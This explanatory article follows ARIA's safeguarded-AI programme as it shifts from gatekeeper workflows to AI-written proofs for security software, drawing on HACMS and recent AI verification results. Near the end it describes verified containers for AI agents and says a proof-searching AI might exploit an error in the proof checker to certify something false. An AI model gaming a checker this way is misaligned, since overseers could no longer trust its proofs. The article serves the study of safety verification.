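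Dalrymple handed over to Ammann some time between that interview and May 2026. The notice on ARIA's programme page is undated, but it names Kathleen Fisher as chief executive, and she had not yet started that job in late November. The change of director explains little of the change of plan, since ARIA says that Dalrymple chose to hand over and that Ammann had in effect been running the programme alongside him. ARIA also did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives, and it expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

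### What Ammann kept and what she gave up

In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann summarises the original aim as a demonstration that would help build a consensus on gatekeepers. She broadened the demonstration and dropped the goal of building that consensus.

| | 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A gatekeeper workflow and a trained controller with a safety proof | An open-source toolkit for fleets of AI agents |
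| Subject of the proofs | AI systems that run or advise on physical operations | Software first; later hardware, physical control systems and scientific models |
| First demonstration | One narrow field, such as balancing a power grid | Cybersecurity |
| Route to wider safety | International consensus on gatekeepers | Societal resilience |
| Time allowed for the wider aim | Under 15 years | None stated |

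Much of the technical plan is unchanged. A specification may still limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For physical systems, Ammann still describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup, and a single certificate that covers all three. But this now belongs to a later stage, and she gives no date for it.

The programme's standard for success has changed more than its mathematics. Dalrymple wanted an AI system that controlled real operations, or advised the people who did, and beat existing methods. Ammann defines success during the programme's lifetime as "credible proof points", meaning applications that show AI-assisted proofs working on important systems, and a toolkit that makes them possible. An ordinary network gateway written and verified by AI agents would qualify, so the programme could succeed without any AI system ever acting under a safety guarantee.

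Ammann would probably answer that the gateway is a first step. She wants to make progress in what she calls scope and scale. Scope is the range of systems that people can model formally, from simple programs to machines that interact with weather and people. Scale is how close the verified product gets to real use, from a toy example to software that survives years of changes and attacks. A grid controller is hard mainly because of its scope. In cybersecurity the models are simpler, so teams can work on scale first. That order makes sense for learning to verify big systems, but it postpones the part that Dickson and other critics thought would take longest.

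### An aim that needs no treaty

Ammann gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had progressed faster than expected, which was also why Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning award. The second is that a "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely".

She offers no evidence in the thesis for this second judgement. Dalrymple did not mention it in the November interview, where he explained the change entirely by the pace of AI. But the two reasons are connected, because an agreement is timely only if it comes before the AI systems it is supposed to govern. Faster progress therefore brings the deadline forward. An agreement that governments might have reached by 2032 could now be too late, even if they are as willing to negotiate as before.

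According to the technology news site CW Pakistan, Dalrymple estimated that AI might be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026, and could then help improve its own foundations. He reportedly called the transition high-risk and warned that society may be entering it without enough awareness or preparation.

Ammann defines societal resilience only loosely, but her examples make the idea fairly clear. AI would help build secure software, hardware and infrastructure. Organisations could use AI in dangerous work because its output would come with guarantees, and scientists could use AI-written models that people can inspect. If this worked, society would suffer less from attacks and faults, including those caused by AI systems that nobody had checked.

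Resilience is attractive because it requires no agreement. Gatekeepers protect the public from the most dangerous AI only if almost every developer uses them, but a water company that installs a verified gateway is harder to attack from then on, whatever its neighbours or foreign AI companies do. Dalrymple's 2024 model was a stag hunt, in which restraint is worthwhile only if others show it too. Installing a gateway is closer to hunting hares, which a hunter can do alone.

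Resilience may even make an agreement harder to reach. In the 2024 model, players accept a long wait because they fear an accident with mainstream AI. If better defences reduced the accident risk from 50 to 20 per cent, racing would be less disastrous, but the longest wait players would accept would fall from about 17 years to about five. This argument is limited because secure software prevents only some of the accidents that the model covers. Still, it suggests that the new aim is a substitute for the old one rather than a slower route to it.

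In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to possible applicants published in SoTA Letters, Ammann compares the task to preparing computers that could not handle the change of date in 2000. Thousands of teams fixed the problem in advance, and little went wrong. She admits that nobody knows the date this time, whereas the programmers of 1998 had an exact deadline and could plan backwards from it. For attacks with AI, the date may already have passed for some systems. ARIA's cybersecurity call of 20 May 2026 notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

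Ammann thinks defenders should use the same models to find and repair flaws. But better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, and defenders must also install the repairs on systems they can't easily switch off. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, while each repair fixes only one.

### Six weeks to build, one to attack

The call offered £20m to two kinds of team. ARIA wanted three to six "blue teams" to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, at about £2.5m to £3.5m each. It also wanted one independent "red team" to attack everything they built, for £2m to £3m. The work goes in cycles of eight weeks:

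1. Each blue team agrees a target with ARIA and states its threat model, which sets out what an attacker is assumed to be able to do.
2. For six weeks the team builds the component and proves that it meets its specification. The red team can watch the work throughout.
3. For one week the red team tries to break the component. It reports every attempt, and gives enough detail for others to repeat any that succeed.
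4. In the last week the blue team studies the report and chooses its next target with ARIA, usually a harder one.

Besides the proofs, ARIA judges the choice of target, which should protect many other systems or stand at a point that attackers have to pass, and whether the team has a believable plan for getting people to use the software. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, but they own the software. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to somebody else or require an open licence. For the first teams that year would end in November 2028, so some evidence about adoption will arrive after the programme has closed.

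The short cycles are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. They also make it hard for a project to be late, because its target is never more than eight weeks away and ARIA can adjust the next one. Outsiders could still judge progress if ARIA published each target as the team declared it, along with the red team's report. The call describes the reports as an external record of how each system held up but sets no date for publishing them.

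The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, and all of them end by 30 November 2027. That is 65 weeks, enough for eight cycles with one week left over. ARIA also planned an interim workshop and a final showcase, so seven cycles is more likely. If the teams started on time, they faced their first attacks in mid-October and will face the second in the week beginning 8 December.

Late applicants will have less time. ARIA originally intended to review new applications about once a month, but according to its funding page it now reviews them in quarterly batches and may make no awards from a batch. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice, gives 31 October 2026 as one cut-off, and the funding page does not yet list the next. If the next cut-off falls at the end of January and ARIA takes two months to choose teams and sign contracts, as it planned to in the summer,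 those teams would start in April with time for four cycles.

### Eight projects and one week of attacks

ARIA backed eight projects with £22m, more projects and more money than it had planned. Its programme page lists two of the targets, containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The page gives no separate deadlines, so the projects share the call's end date of November 2027.

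The average project gets £2.75m. ARIA expected a blue team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles, computing could cost up to £1.4m, about half the average grant. In most earlier verification projects, nearly all the cost was experts' time, so with this budget ARIA is betting that AI will do most of the proving.

The larger number of projects may weaken the attacks. ARIA had told applicants for the red-team contract to expect three to five blue teams at a time. Even if the red team counts as one of the eight projects, it has seven systems to attack in the same week. It can prepare during the six weeks of building and use AI to work faster, but a week of attacks split among that many systems is still a milder test of each component than the one that gave ARIA confidence in the whole approach.

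### What HACMS did in four and a half years

That test took place in HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite it as proof that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's methods and results. Fisher led HACMS and now leads ARIA, so this is the sponsors' own account, but much of it concerns attacks by professional penetration testers.

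The testers first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in every one. They connected to a quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

The researchers then had three 18-month phases to do better. In the first, they rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and delivered it after 16 months. They proved that the software was memory-safe, which rules out a large family of common attacks. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The testers had the source code and another six weeks but failed to break in. The new quadcopter was slightly less capable than the old one, with about 80 per cent of the original's ability to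 follow a route by GPS.

The second phase was more realistic, because manufacturers can rarely replace all the software in a vehicle. The researchers used seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for the critical software and one for an unverified camera program. This time the testers started with full administrator's rights over the camera's partition. During a flight they destroyed the camera program but could not get out of the partition or affect the flight. Boeing used the same design on a helicopter that can carry two pilots. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling, and the flight test came 18 months ahead of schedule.

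In the third phase the researchers added a verified "geofence", which kept the helicopter inside a permitted area even if a disloyal mechanic had loaded malicious software. They also studied how to use their methods in ground robots, satellites and ships.

The quadcopter took 16 months and ARIA's first teams have 15. Since HACMS succeeded without today's AI, it seems realistic to expect several verified components to survive the red team by the end of 2027. But the HACMS teams had some advantages. seL4 already existed, and its designers had spent many years on it. Data61, Galois, Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota and Boeing all contributed, whereas an ARIA team may have three people. The researchers could also rewrite the quadcopter's software in new programming languages they had designed to make proofs easier.

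HACMS gives less reason for optimism about adoption. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs, and that contractors would then use their new skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. Nine years later, Ammann describes formal methods as a specialist's tool that has not become an industry standard. Besides cost, Fisher and colleagues noted that verified software was often slower and took longer to reach the market, and that software companies seldom had to pay for the damage their bugs caused.

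### How much AI has changed the price of a proof

According to ARIA's call, verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues count 22, of which nine went into improving the tools. At the rate in ARIA's call, four people working for 15 months could verify about 1,700 lines, while a modern browser has millions.

By 2025 AI could already do some of this work. The call cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which ordinary language models had to write code and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a highly automated checker, but on only 27 per cent in Lean. The specifications were supplied, so the models did not have to work out what the code should do.

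Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries, published in October 2026, went much further. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. A Russian account, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explains the method. Google's tests feed random inputs to a library and check for crashes. Anthropic automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure.

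The proofs cover "every starting condition" instead of a sample, as guaranteed-safe AI requires, and they apply to software that people already use. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines, longer than the entire seL4 proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The result also overturns HACMS's advice against verifying existing code, which was based on people finding it easier to write a program and its proof together. But most of the new proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the seL4 kernel does what its specification requires. They show that a library won't misuse memory, but a memory-safe library can still accept a forged password. Claude did prove the stronger kind of property in at least one case, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method follows the published standard.

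*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits spent six months preparing to review the Miden VM, a new system for running programs with cryptographic proofs of their results. AI agents built four tools from scratch, including a formal model of the system, and produced 95 machine-checked proofs about its core library. The tools also exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money. Dahlgren says the company could not have done this two years earlier. ARIA's teams have only six weeks per cycle, so they will probably need to choose systems that already have a formal model, or spend their first cycles writing one.

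### What a verified component leaves out

One of ARIA's suggested targets for such a guarantee is a control plane for WireGuard, software that creates encrypted tunnels between devices. The control plane decides which devices may use the tunnels. Suppose a grid company relies on one and revokes access for an engineer's stolen laptop. A proof would show that the control plane never again issues settings that let the laptop reach a substation, whatever messages anyone sends and in whatever order.

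In one respect this guarantee is stronger than any proof about the grid itself could be. ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber", attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. The proof can cover every possible sequence of bits, so it needs no model of the attacker's motives, skill or tools, and a more intelligent attacker has no advantage. A guarantee for an AI system that deals with people is much harder in this respect, because the world model has to include how they might respond.

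The drawback is that many real attacks fall outside the claim. ARIA's example assumes that the tunnels' encryption and the process that issues identities to devices are sound. A thief who persuades the help desk to issue a new identity can get in even though the proof is correct. ARIA also excludes badly configured systems, supply-chain tampering and attacks that measure a chip's physical behaviour. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. ARIA claims that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year, a figure that applies to that share and assumes that defenders could stop all of it.

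Even within pure cybersecurity, a proof depends on its model of the machine. In 2011 a researcher reported 325 bugs in C compilers, which turn source code into processor instructions. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. They lay in a part that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. The verified part was much more reliable in his tests than the same part of every other compiler.

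ARIA therefore wants teams to extend their proofs from source code down to compiled code and eventually to the chip. Anthropic's proofs already cover code compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. Android phones normally use ARM processors, which run different compiled code, so those proofs do not carry over directly. ARIA also invites teams to verify the proof checkers themselves. An AI that searches hard enough for a proof may instead find an error in the checker, and a single error could let it certify something false.

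The project on containing AI agents comes closest to the programme's original subject. A verified container might guarantee that an agent cannot read files or open connections that its owner has not allowed, much as seL4 kept the HACMS testers inside the camera's partition. It would give no assurance about how the agent uses its permitted connections. If a grid company lets an agent set the output of its power stations, the container will pass on a setting even if it would cause a blackout. Ruling out that setting requires a model of the grid and a limit on the risk, which the original plan was supposed to supply.

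ARIA's change of course seems to have attracted little direct criticism. The closest comes from Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that AI has made it feasible to verify much larger targets, but they argue that the slow part is now deciding what to prove, with which model and on what assumptions. They have a commercial interest in this argument because their company can sell that expertise, but Ammann also concedes in her letter that getting specifications right for real systems is "genuinely hard". Dickson made the same point about biology and physics in 2024, and it apparently holds for software too, although software engineers have much better models to start from.

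### A fixed end date and some open questions

When ARIA invited applications for the machine-learning award in 2025, it said the programme would end at the end of 2027. Ammann kept that date, but less work now has to be finished by then. The original plan was to produce a controller, several products and the finished toolkit in the last two years. The new plan keeps the toolkit, and the main demonstrations are now security components that take eight weeks each.

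Ammann does not claim to know how far this will get. She asks how quickly AI-assisted proofs can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, and where the "ambitious frontier" will be in 2027. ARIA will decide whether to open another applications call that year based partly on the answers. With only months left, such a call could start a return to physical systems, but there would hardly be time to complete it.

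She also asks who will maintain the toolkit after the programme ends, a job once meant for the machine-learning organisation. The verified components need users too. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after 2027, which is plausible for a toolkit, but it would be hard to hold anyone accountable if those applications never appeared.

She is also unsure whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The plan assumes that AI agents can help a great deal without anyone having to trust them blindly. If the models became less reliable before 2030, a sound checker would still reject their false proofs, but a subtle omission from a specification could pass every check.
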